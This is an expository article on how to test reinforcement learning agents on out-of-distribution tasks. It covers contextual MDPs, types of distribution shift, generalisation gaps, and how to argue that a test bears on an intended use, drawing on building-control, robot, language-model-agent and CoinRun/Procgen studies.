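# Testing reinforcement learning agents on tasks that are both new to them and relevant to their use

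## Training tasks, test tasks and what counts as out of distribution

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of its actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers use this method to train programs that play games or control robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long jobs with software tools. The tasks a program trains on are seldom exactly the ones people later use it for. For example, a robot may practise in simulation and then work in a real kitchen. To find out beforehand how well the training carries over, a tester needs tasks that differ from the training tasks, and has to decide how and by how much they should differ.

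### A small game

DoorKey is a game in MiniGrid, an open-source collection of two-dimensional grid worlds. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes the player's task as picking up a key, unlocking a door with it and getting to a green goal square. The program that plays is called the *agent*. At each step it receives an observation of the grid and takes one of six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, or toggle, which opens doors. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters.

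An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or the step limit, and the *return* is the total *reward* in an episode. A DoorKey agent gets a return of 0 if it fails to reach the goal in time and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives two examples for a level with a limit of 640 steps: a direct route of 18 steps gives a return of 0.9747, and a route of 28 steps gives 0.9606.

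A single DoorKey layout, with its rules and its reward, is one *task*. The standard mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Much early research trained and tested agents on the same task. An agent trained and tested on this one layout can do very well by memorising 18 moves, but those moves no longer work if the key is on another square.

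### Many tasks in one description

To describe a test on other tasks we need an object that holds the whole collection. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process, which they write as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

The new element is *C*, the set of contexts. A *context* *c* is whatever fixes the task, such as a random seed, a label or a list of settings. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context from the distribution *p(c)* and then a starting situation from *p(s′|c)*. The context stays the same until the episode ends. *S′* covers what changes during the episode, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open, so the full state is the pair (*s′*, *c*). The function *φ* maps that pair to an observation in the set *O* and determines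 whether the agent can see the context or has to work it out. The layout, the physics, the reward and everything else except the set of actions may depend on the context.

For DoorKey, the context could be a list that includes the grid's size and the key's position and colour. Each entry is a *factor of variation*, a property that the tester can set separately. According to *BabyAI* (2018), a MiniGrid object can have one of six colours, and room sizes are often adjustable. In other games the tester can set only a seed, which generates new levels but gives no control over how they differ from the old ones.

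The tester then picks two subsets of *C*, a training set *C*<sub>train</sub> and a test set *C*<sub>test</sub>. Restricting the process to a subset means keeping only those contexts and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to one. The agent trains on the first restricted process, and its score is its average return on the second. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts a definition in which the two sets must not share any contexts. Kirk and colleagues do not require this. In the usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the agent trains on 200 fixed levels and is tested on levels drawn from the full set, which in principle includes the 200.

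Even when training and test tasks don't overlap, a test task can consist of situations the agent already met in training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 40 starting situations in a maze of four connected rooms and built two test sets from them. The first changed only the agent's starting position and direction, so an agent could have reached any of its starting situations while exploring during training. The second also moved the doorways to an arrangement absent from training, which guarantees that the agent had never been in the test situations. Both sets consist of unseen tasks in the formal sense, and agents that explored more in training did better on both.

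### Out of which distribution?

A test task is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from outside the distribution that produced the training tasks. An unseen task can still be in distribution, such as a new layout from the same generator with the same settings. Whether a task is OOD depends on the training set. A level with a purple key is OOD for an agent that trained only on red and blue keys, but not for one that trained on all six colours.

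The label OOD also doesn't specify what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components, any of which may differ between training and test. In DoorKey, each of these changes would count as OOD: the key could start in another room (initial state), the agent's view could be blurred (observation), the network could run at lower numerical precision (policy implementation), a slippery floor could carry the agent two squares at a time (transition dynamics), or the reward could come from reaching a box instead of the green square (reward).

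The choice of which change to test can reverse a comparison between agents. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of mostly visual changes, including tasks for a simulated robot hand. Under the hard colour changes, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its training success rate and the method SGQN about 64%. Under the hard changes of camera view, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. The percentages are approximate because the training scores come from digitised learning curves, but that error is far too small to explain the reversal. Which method is "more robust out of distribution" therefore depends on the type of change, which the phrase leaves out.

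Researchers also differ on how far apart the training and test distributions must be for a test to count as out of distribution. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) use the term only for test distributions that do not share support with training, where support is the set of tasks that have any chance of appearing. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use a looser standard. Their agents cross a grid with hidden obstacles and a hidden goal. In training, the chance of an obstacle on a square is proportional to e<sup>−αd</sup>, where *d* is the distance from the centre and α is a positive constant; in the test, it is proportional to e<sup>αd</sup>. Obstacles and goals cluster near the centre in training and near the edge in the test. They prove that the two distributions separate completely as α grows without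 limit. At any finite α, though, every square has some chance of holding an obstacle or goal under both distributions, so a test layout could also have appeared in training, though rarely.

Testers of language-model agents usually define new tasks by family, because there is no short list of physical settings to vary. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports results on 179 tasks from the agent benchmark Claw-Eval, all from families that contributed nothing to the synthetic training data. The new training method raised the share solved at the first attempt from 54.34% to 62.92%. Here, "out of distribution" means outside the data for the reinforcement-learning stage, and doesn't account for what the underlying language model was trained on before that.

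### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

When the factors of variation are numbers, the tester can say where a test task lies in relation to the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues use an example with two factors, friction and the strength of gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph with friction along one axis and gravity along the other, the training set is two lines that meet at the corner (1, 1). They then place several test tasks:

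| Friction | Gravity | Relation to the training tasks | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | on one of the trained lines | interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | both values trained, never together | recombination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | both values trained, never together | recombination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | friction below the trained range | extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | both values above the trained range | extrapolation in both |

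Interpolation can still test generalisation if the agent trained on only some of the values within each parameter's range. For example, an agent trained at frictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has not encountered a friction of 0.55.

Kirk and colleagues call recombination "combinatorial interpolation", but their definition does not quite fit their example. They define it as falling inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. For the two lines, the hull is a triangle that covers only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Their own examples add up to 1.4 and 1.0, so they lie outside the triangle, though still within the square of all pairs whose values appeared separately in training. From here on, recombination is meant in this broader sense. It ranges from points like (0.9, 0.9), a small step from the training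 lines, to (0.5, 0.5), where the agent has to handle weak gravity and low friction together after meeting them only one at a time.

Colours and object types have no order, so an agent can't interpolate between red and blue, and any colour missing from the training set counts as extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation on an ordered factor to be easiest for an agent, followed by new combinations that involve unordered factors, then extrapolation on an ordered factor, and finally new values of an unordered factor. They base this order on reasoning rather than measurements. They also expect the breadth of training to matter. An agent trained only on the two lines never sees friction and gravity change together, so it has no evidence that they can. Training it on a band around the lines would provide some.

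Published experiments use overlapping labels for these cases. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains a simulated cheetah on the lower part of a range of target speeds from 0.1 to 3.0 and tests it on the higher part. The paper calls this OOD, and it is a case of extrapolation. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a robot learns to put a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl, and the "out-of-domain" test swaps the two containers, which is recombination. Moeini and colleagues hold out some target speeds from within the trained range and call these tasks unseen but in distribution. They also criticise earlier work for presenting interpolation as something stronger. In their chessboard example, the training goals lie only on black squares, so every white square is a new task, but the agent can reach it by blending routes it already knows to the surrounding squares.

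### The generalisation gap

Write *J*(π, *C′*) for the average return of policy π on the tasks in the set *C′*. The *generalisation gap* is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

A large gap means that much of what the agent could do in training did not carry over. The converse fails, and an agent that acts at random shows why. Suppose it stumbles through DoorKey with an average return of 0.02 on the training layouts. It owes nothing to those layouts, so on new ones of the same difficulty it again averages 0.02, and its gap is zero. (If the test layouts are harder or easier, the gap moves for that reason alone.)

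The gap between training and test return can also mislead when agents are competent. Wibowo and colleagues also report results from the driving simulator CARLA, where the return of the method DrQ fell from about 38 in training to 23 under the hard weather and lighting changes, while that of the method SRM fell from about 92 to 45. DrQ has a much smaller gap, about 15 points against 47, and loses a smaller fraction of its training return. But SRM still scores almost twice as much as DrQ under the changed conditions, so it is the better choice for them.

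Kirk and colleagues recommend return on the test tasks as the main measure, reported alongside the gap between training and test return. They suggest using the gap to break ties, or when users care more about performance in use staying close to what they saw in training than about it being as high as possible. This seems right, provided a report gives the average return on both the training and test tasks, not only the difference.

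### Zero-shot tests and tests that allow adaptation

A score also depends on how the agent may use its experience of the test task. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent gets no further training on that task. Kirk and colleagues make this precise by scoring the return within a single episode, during which the agent can still adapt. For example, a policy with memory can detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and walk differently for the rest of the episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies this kind of adaptation. Gravity or friction is constant within an episode but hidden from the agent, which infers it from what has happened so far.

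Other tests let the agent carry experience from one episode to the next on the same task. Beck and colleagues call such a run of episodes a trial, and describe it by its length *H* and the number *K* of opening episodes whose return does not count. When *K* = 0, the agent has to perform from its first step, while a larger *K* lets it explore without lowering its score, and it may learn to take risks that would be foolish if every episode counted. Some methods update the network's parameters between episodes. Others, such as RL², keep the parameters fixed and carry the network's memory over to the next episode.

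"No parameter updates" is therefore a weaker condition than "zero-shot". The agents of Moeini and colleagues keep fixed parameters throughout the test, but they cannot see the goal or the obstacles. They find these over many episodes on the same grid, and their returns rise as the episodes accumulate. An average over all the episodes therefore reflects both how well the agent performs on its first attempt at a new grid and how fast it learns that grid. Moeini and colleagues add that language models can improve in the same way when earlier attempts and their rewards remain in the prompt. Whether the test is OOD is a separate question, since an agent can meet an unfamiliar task with or without the chance to practise on it. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know how many episodes the agent had on each test task, whether its memory or parameters carried over between them, and which episodes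 counted towards the score.

### Near copies and arbitrary novelty

These definitions let a tester say exactly how test tasks differ from training tasks, but they do not settle which difference to choose. A tester can easily choose tasks that are too similar to the training tasks or too different from them. If people will use the agent on DoorKey levels, then DoorKey levels with the key one square to the left are relevant, but an agent can pass them with a policy that fails as soon as the door is in another wall. At the other extreme, a tester could reverse the rules so that touching the key ends the game, without any sign of this in what the agent observes. Every agent that had learned DoorKey properly would fail, and the tester would learn nothing about how it does on the levels people want it to play. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can always construct collections of tasks in which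 generalisation to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them.

Real results fall between these extremes and raise the same difficulty. *π_RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve robot-control models on their training tasks and tested whether the improvement carried over to OOD settings. It did in two simulators, ManiSkill and CALVIN, where mainly the surroundings had changed. In a third, MetaWorld, the test used different manipulation tasks, and performance fluctuated without significant improvement. For a buyer whose robot will do the same jobs in a different building, the ManiSkill and CALVIN results matter and the MetaWorld result is close to irrelevant. The MetaWorld result matters most to a buyer who expects to assign new jobs every month.

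## Making the case that a test bears on the intended use

Different buyers need different tests, so the tester has to write down the intended use before choosing test tasks, and then explain why scores on those tasks bear on that use. The three main arguments are that the test tasks are a sample of the tasks the agent will face in use, that they contain whatever makes the use hard, and that scores on them have already predicted performance in use. Each argument fails under different conditions, and many tests need more than one.

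### Writing down the intended use

A usable description of the intended use covers who will use the agent and where, which factors will vary there, which of those factors training cannot cover, and which failures matter. Kirk and colleagues describe such factors for several applications. For a self-driving car, the journey determines the reward, the location determines the starting situation, the weather and time of day change what the sensors pick up, and the road surface changes how the car moves. The developer may be able to train only in certain cities or weather, but the car has to work in others too. In medicine, each patient is a context, because patients differ in their measurements and in how they react to a treatment. Their medical history reveals some of these differences in advance.

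The description should also record which factors the agent will be able to observe. A tester can include the floor's exact friction in the agent's observations in simulation, but nobody can supply that number on a real floor. A simulated test that includes it is therefore likely to overstate how well the agent will do.

Training may not cover a factor because, for example, a city refuses permission for trial drives, a simulator has no model of wet leaves, or next year's products don't exist yet. The tester can't test on next year's products either, but can keep some of this year's out of training and test on those instead. If training does cover the full range a factor takes in use, fresh samples from that range are enough to test it.

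Failures need their own entry because the reward may not reflect how bad they are. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, train agents to run the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of simulated buildings. The reward at each step is

$$r = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left(T_z - T_z^{\text{target}}\right)^2 - w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E},$$

where *Z* is the number of separately controlled zones, *T<sub>z</sub>* is the temperature in zone *z*, *E* is the energy used, τ<sub>E</sub> is the average energy use of a conventional controller in that type of building and climate, and *w<sub>E</sub>* sets how much energy matters compared with comfort. In an office with 15 zones, one zone that is 5 °C too cold adds 25 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.7 to the penalty. That is the same penalty as having every zone about 1.3 °C off target, although the people in the cold zone would hardly see it that way.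 The energy term can cause a worse problem. At high values of *w<sub>E</sub>*, agents in small offices learned to save energy by turning the system off. A description of the use should therefore name the outcomes that users won't accept and how often they could tolerate them, and the tester should count these separately from the return.

### Drawing the test tasks from the use

If the tester draws test tasks at random from the tasks the agent will meet in use, the average score estimates average performance in use, and ordinary statistics give the margin of error. For example, if the agent fails on none of *n* independently drawn tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in use is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*. For 100 tasks, the limit is about 3%. The tester doesn't need to understand what makes the tasks hard, but does need a list or generator of tasks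 that matches the use. The argument fails if the match is poor or the use changes after the tester draws the sample.

Taboga and colleagues built such a generator for buildings and used it to produce 1,000 of each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, retail stores, small offices and medium offices. The houses reproduce statistical characteristics of Québec's housing stock. The other buildings start from reference designs for commercial buildings and vary in size, orientation, window area, insulation and air leakage, across 16 locations in North America. The researchers put 90% of the buildings in the training set and 10% in the test set, with each location represented in the same proportion in both.

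One of their experiments used the 100 test houses over 90 days of winter, with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty. It compared three approaches:

- One hundred specialists each trained on a single test house and then controlled that house.
- A generalist trained on houses from the training set, with a new house in every episode.
- Another generalist trained in the same way but also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

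The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the generalist with the extra facts did better than the one without. Both generalists usually kept the temperature near the target, but the transfer failed on a few of the 100 houses. The specialists performed consistently on all 100.

These results are direct evidence of how a generalist will perform in another house from the same generator, in winter and with the same kind of target. It will probably control the temperature adequately, with a small chance of failing. The owner of a particular house can't tell whether the agent will fail there unless failures correlate with something measurable, such as an unusual floor plan.

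Conclusions about other buildings need more support. Every location appears in the training set, so the split does not test agents in cities outside the 16. A tester interested in new cities would hold out whole locations. All the houses also lie in a single climate zone, and a winter test does not show how agents perform in summer. In a separate experiment, Taboga and colleagues trained agents directly on eight of the test houses. With a constant target and no energy penalty, these agents beat the conventional controller on all eight houses in one season and on none in the other.

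Every building in the benchmark is simulated. Taboga and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained in the same simulator, EnergyPlus, were deployed directly in real buildings, but that work used calibrated simulations. One aim of training on thousands of generated buildings is to reduce the need for an accurate model of each one, so the earlier success only partly supports the new approach.

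The benchmark also has settings in which the building type changes between training and test, for instance from retail stores to small offices. These settings use deliberately contrasting types rather than a random sample of any user's buildings, so a tester has to justify them in another way.

### Choosing tasks with the same difficulty

Often the tester cannot sample tasks from the intended use, because the use lies in the future or the situations that matter are rare. The tester can then look for tasks that are hard for the same reason as the use. Suppose a firm wants to control the heating in large hotels, which are not among the benchmark's six building types. If the hotels have central equipment that serves many rooms, medium offices could stand in for them, since one action there can change the temperature in several zones at once. Houses could not, because each has only one controlled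 zone. Small offices would also be unsuitable, because each zone has its own heating and cooling unit, even though heat moves between zones.

This argument fails if the agent can score well without dealing with the difficulty. In one version of the building tasks, the target temperature follows the hours when people are present. An agent that observes the time of day could learn the timetable and do well without learning to respond to a change in the target. Taboga and colleagues also provide a version with random targets, so the time of day does not predict the target. They acknowledge that typical occupants do not behave this way, but the random targets are arguably the better test for a firm whose customers will change the thermostat whenever they like.

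The intended use may also contain a difficulty that the test lacks. If hotel guests leave windows open all night and nobody does so in the test offices, an agent that scores well in the offices may not do well in the hotel. A realistic appearance does not guarantee that a test's results will carry over to the use, and realistic training domains do not necessarily transfer best either.

To check that a test measures the difficulty it is meant to measure, the tester can change only that difficulty and see whether scores change with it. This requires separate control over each factor. Kirk and colleagues therefore object to benchmarks that let researchers set only a seed, because a researcher who wants to study one factor must first label the generated levels or take the generator apart. They recommend combining generation with control. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a generator lays out the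 levels while the researcher controls how they look. In MiniHack, the researcher can specify an entire task, or specify part of it and let the generator fill in the rest.

### Scores that have predicted performance in use

The most direct argument for a test is a record of successful predictions. Somebody tests a group of agents, puts the same agents to use, and checks whether the results agree. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* agents without ties it is

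$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between an agent's rank on the test and its rank in use. The value is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With five agents, swapping only the top two gives ρ = 0.9. Even a high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the best agent on the test is the best one in use.

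Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, carried out a large study of this kind on a robot finger with three joints, which moves in a bowl-shaped arena containing a cube. An encoder, a neural network trained beforehand on simulated images, compresses each camera image into ten numbers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning turns those numbers, together with the angles and speeds of the joints, into movements. The encoder stays fixed while the policy learns.

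They trained 240 encoders of two related kinds. For the task of reaching the cube, they trained 20 policies on each encoder, or 4,800. Pushing the cube to a goal takes about ten times as much computation, so they trained only 10 policies on each of 96 encoders, or 960. They then repeated both sets of runs with a penalty that pushes the weights in the policy's first layer towards zero, bringing the total to 11,520 policies.

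The cube's colour was the main factor they held out. The encoders had seen cubes in eight colours, and the policies trained on four of these. There were seven test conditions:

| Object and place | Colours |
|---|---|
| Simulated cube | the four that the policy trained on |
| Simulated cube | seen by the encoder but not by the policy ("OOD1") |
| Simulated cube | new to both ("OOD2") |
| Simulated sphere, a shape new to both | each of the three groups of colours above, as three conditions |
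| Physical robot | red at first, later green and blue |

Träuble and colleagues also tested each encoder on a task that requires no robot movement. They trained small networks to predict the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured the networks' errors on images with changed colours. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as this task.

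A policy's training reward and the encoder's image-reconstruction error were both reasonable guides to reward on colours that only the policy had not seen, but neither predicted reward on colours that were also new to the encoder. Scores on the proxy task were significantly correlated with reward under both kinds of colour change. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the preprint of the study, charts the correlations for reaching. With colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between the proxy score and the reward was between about 0.8 and 0.9, depending on whether the policies were trained with the penalty. When the proxy task used images from the real robot instead, the correlation with reward in simulation was between about 0.6 and 0.7. The correlations for pushing were also strong.

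The proxy task plausibly works because it is hard for the same reason as the robot's task. Most of the correlation came from predictions of the cube's position and rotation, and a finger can't reach a cube that the system has lost track of. Here the proxy's record of predicting performance and the argument from shared difficulty support each other.

The results with the sphere show why such measurements are a better guide than intuition. Neither the encoders nor the policies had been trained on a sphere, yet when it had the familiar colours, all 960 policies in this test brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. With colours new to the encoder, almost 70% still did. The object's shape seems to matter little for a task that only requires touching it, even though a new shape sounds like a drastic change.

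Träuble and colleagues first ran 960 of the reaching policies on the physical robot, with a red cube in two positions. Policies that did well on new colours in simulation tended to do well on the robot, and both versions of the proxy score predicted success, especially the version that used real images. They then tested 50 policies whose encoders had high scores on real images, using green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. This second test is weaker evidence for the proxy score because it had no comparison group of policies with low-scoring encoders. For pushing on the real robot, they show successful episodes but report no success rate.

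The study has other limits. All the encoders were variational autoencoders, all the policies used one learning algorithm, and the work covers one robot. Träuble and colleagues warn against transferring the conclusions directly to other applications. The easily computed score also measures only the encoder, so it can't help anyone choose between two policies that share one. The version of the score that worked best for the real robot needed labelled images from that robot, so the tester already had some data from the intended use.

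### Newer evidence from language-model agents

The proxy from the 2021 robot finger study does not carry over directly to language-model agents, which have no comparable fixed encoder of camera images. More recent studies have tested whether benchmark scores for such agents predict anything beyond the benchmark. The results so far are mixed, and they cover far fewer agents than the robot finger study did.

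*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers judge agents by how well their ranking on known tasks predicts their ranking on new ones, which it calls predictive validity. Its main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams entered language-model agents for tasks in operating and maintaining industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers also scored them on a hidden set. The rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning part of the competition, and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution part (95% interval about −0.64 to 0.45).

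Patel and colleagues treat the result for execution as only suggestive. The interval is so wide that the public ranking may have carried some information or none, though a strong positive correlation is unlikely. In planning, the ranking stayed fairly similar from the public set to the hidden one, but the average score fell by 11.3 points. The public scores also took only eight distinct values among the 20 teams, so some teams were tied.

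They conclude that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment. The competition supports the narrower claim that a hidden set of benchmark tasks is closer to the intended use than a public set that teams can tune their agents on. The hidden set is still a benchmark, however, and no operator ran these agents on real equipment.

Patel and colleagues propose three checks that are useful to a tester comparing several agents. The mildest is to split the tasks at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. They regard a pass as uninformative and a failure as damning. A stronger check is to rank the agents on all groups of tasks except one and see whether the ranking holds on the group left out, for example when moving from chillers to hydraulic pumps. The strongest is to reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking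 holds. None of these changes should matter to an agent that can do the job. They would count rank correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks as support for their concern. The paper proposes this study as future work and reports no new experiments.

Another result suggests that a separate set of cheap tests may not fill the gap. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tried to predict how agents built on six language models would do on individual tasks. Each time, it fitted a prediction rule to five of the models and applied it to the sixth. A rule based on the model's benchmark score and three measures of the task's complexity explained about 15% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.152). Adding scores from a separate set of held-out probes raised R² to 0.154, while adding each model's own results on other tasks lowered it to 0.083.

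Six models are too few to show that probes are useless. Träuble and colleagues compared 240 encoders, and they measured the proxy under the same colour change that the policies would face. A general set of probes isn't matched in this way to the tasks it is used to predict. Still, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* shows that one proxy's success on a robot is no reason to assume that another will work for language models.

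A more favourable finding comes from *CivWorldBench* (2026), which reports that language models' scores at forecasting events in simulated worlds with many agents track their scores at forecasting real events. But both tasks are forecasting. An agent's own actions affect what it has to deal with next, so its early mistakes can add up in a way that a forecaster's don't.

A test's record of predicting performance in use can also go out of date, because it comes from a particular group of agents. If developers start to select or train agents for high scores on the test, scores may rise without any change in how the agents perform in use. Testers relying on the record should recheck it from time to time with current agents.

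### The case of a general agent

All this assumes that someone can write down the agent's intended use. Kirk and colleagues argue that "improving generalisation" is too vague a goal without further assumptions. They draw an analogy with the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. In a class of problems this broad, getting better in some settings could mean getting worse in others, so a single general measure of progress is unlikely to exist. They recommend that benchmarks focus on specific problems and test performance under particular challenges, such as visual distractions, random dynamics or rare rewards. Because these are kinds of difficulty and not particular uses, a tester still has to show which of them the intended use involves.

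One reply is that a general agent has no fixed list of uses. A company that releases a general-purpose language-model agent can't know everything customers will ask of it, and any list would soon be out of date. On this view, it makes more sense to test broad abilities that help with unfamiliar tasks of all kinds. This is also the stated rationale for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The analogy with the theorem is also weaker than it looks, because the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no regularities to learn. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, so an agent could get better at nearly all of them at once.

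Whether one score can stand in for many uses, and how well, is partly an empirical question. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of language-model agents on six benchmarks that found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. Apart from measurement error, the correlations would all be high if a single general ability decided the results, and near zero if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The range suggests that there is a shared component, but that it is too weak to rely on for every use. One benchmark is a fair substitute for another when their correlation is 0.85, but a poor one when it is 0.32.

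A general score can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it does not replace a test for the buyer's own purpose. The agent may have no fixed list of uses, but each buyer has some use in mind. The company that makes the agent also knows something about these uses from the requests its customers send. With their permission, it can draw test tasks from those requests and add new ones as the requests change.

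### A household robot

Suppose a firm wants to sell a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher. Its customers are households without technical training. The robot will arrive in a kitchen it has never been in and has to work from the first evening, with no further training. The firm can train it in simulation and in a few rented flats. Leaving a cup on the table is a nuisance and breaking one costs money, while hurting someone with a dropped knife is unacceptable, so the firm decides to count these failures separately. It then lists the factors:

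| Factor | In customers' homes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the kitchen | different in every home | hold out whole kitchens | the firm cannot train in customers' kitchens |
| Shape and material of dishes | common types, and some that the firm has never seen | hold out some, such as glass jugs | customers will keep buying new ones |
| Weight and slipperiness of dishes | empty to full, dry to greasy | train on the full range | the simulator can set both |
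| Lighting | daylight, lamps, glare | train on the full range | the simulator can set it |
| Wet glasses in dim light | common on winter evenings | hold out the combination | there are too many combinations to train on them all |
| Movements of people and pets | frequent and hard to predict | hold out some, such as a child reaching into the dishwasher | training cannot include every movement, and contact is the worst failure |
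| Stairs | present in many homes | ignore | the instructions restrict the robot to one floor |
| Gravity | practically constant | ignore | it does not vary in this use |

Of the two factors marked "ignore", gravity will stay the same whatever the customer does, but the robot may still encounter stairs. The stated use doesn't include them, yet a customer may well leave the robot on a landing. Since a falling robot could injure someone, the firm should reconsider that row. Holding out the combination of wet glasses and dim light also limits training, because the robot can't practice with the two together. The firm may want to add the combination when it trains the version it sells, but then the test results would be for an earlier version.

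To test the robot on realistic kitchen layouts, the firm can sample the homes where it will be used. It might choose 30 at random from its advance orders and ask to test there. Its employees' flats would be easier to arrange, but they may be newer or smaller than the customers' homes. If the robot completes its work in all 30 kitchens, the firm can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 10% of such homes. That may be good enough when a failure means cups left on the table. But injuries have to be far rarer, and the firm could not afford to test enough kitchens to show that they are. To test contact with people, the firm has to stage dangerous situations with dummies and argue that they are hard for the same reasons as the real ones.

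The same kind of argument supports testing with the glass jug. Transparent objects are hard to see, and a robot that can handle a jug it has never encountered may also cope with an unfamiliar vase. The argument would fail if the jug always stood in the middle of the table, because the robot could then find it by its position. The firm should therefore vary where the jug stands.

The firm could also borrow the idea of an easy-to-measure proxy from Träuble and colleagues. It would photograph dishes in the 30 kitchens, label their positions, and measure how accurately each version of the robot's vision system locates them. If this accuracy predicts which versions do best in the kitchens, the firm can screen later versions with photographs alone. But it needs enough versions to test this. With three versions and no ties, there are six possible rankings, so a proxy with no predictive value would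 still give the correct ranking a sixth of the time.

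## Holding out colours, object types and rules

The dishwasher firm plans to hold out whole kitchens, which are new arrangements of familiar things; glass jugs, which are new things; and wet glasses in dim light, which are a new combination. A robot could cope with one of these and fail on another, so the tester has to decide what kind of novelty to hold out as well as how much. Within a single game, the options are, roughly from mild to strong, new random levels, new colours, new combinations of known features, new object types, new physical settings and new rules. In each case, an agent could use some shortcut to earn a high score without having the ability the tester had in mind.

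### New levels from the same generator

The simplest way to get unseen tasks is to generate more levels with the generator that made the training levels. The agent then has to rely on what all the levels have in common and ignore details specific to individual training levels, such as a pit just after the second crate in level 12.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun for an early and influential experiment of this kind. The character starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching the single coin at the right end. Touching any obstacle in between is fatal. A random seed determines everything about the level.

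They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth that got a new level in every episode and met about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had, and then played 10,000 episodes on unseen levels with no further training. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets, and ran it with two neural networks, a small one called Nature-CNN and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. These are some of the percentages of levels solved:

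| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so these agents had played each training level roughly 25,000 times. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, reports substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels. That threshold describes the small network, whose gap between training and new levels was still about 12 points at 4,000 levels, while the deeper network's was under 2. The threshold also depends on the game. In a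 maze game from the same paper, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes still had a gap of about 12 points, which disappeared only at 128,000. Testers therefore have to find out how many levels are enough for their own game and network by training on sets of several sizes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen, which include CoinRun. Under their protocol, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps on the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps on the easy one. When they varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, they found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. In many of the games, return on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. They suggest that a large set contains enough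 easy levels to prepare the agent for the hard ones.

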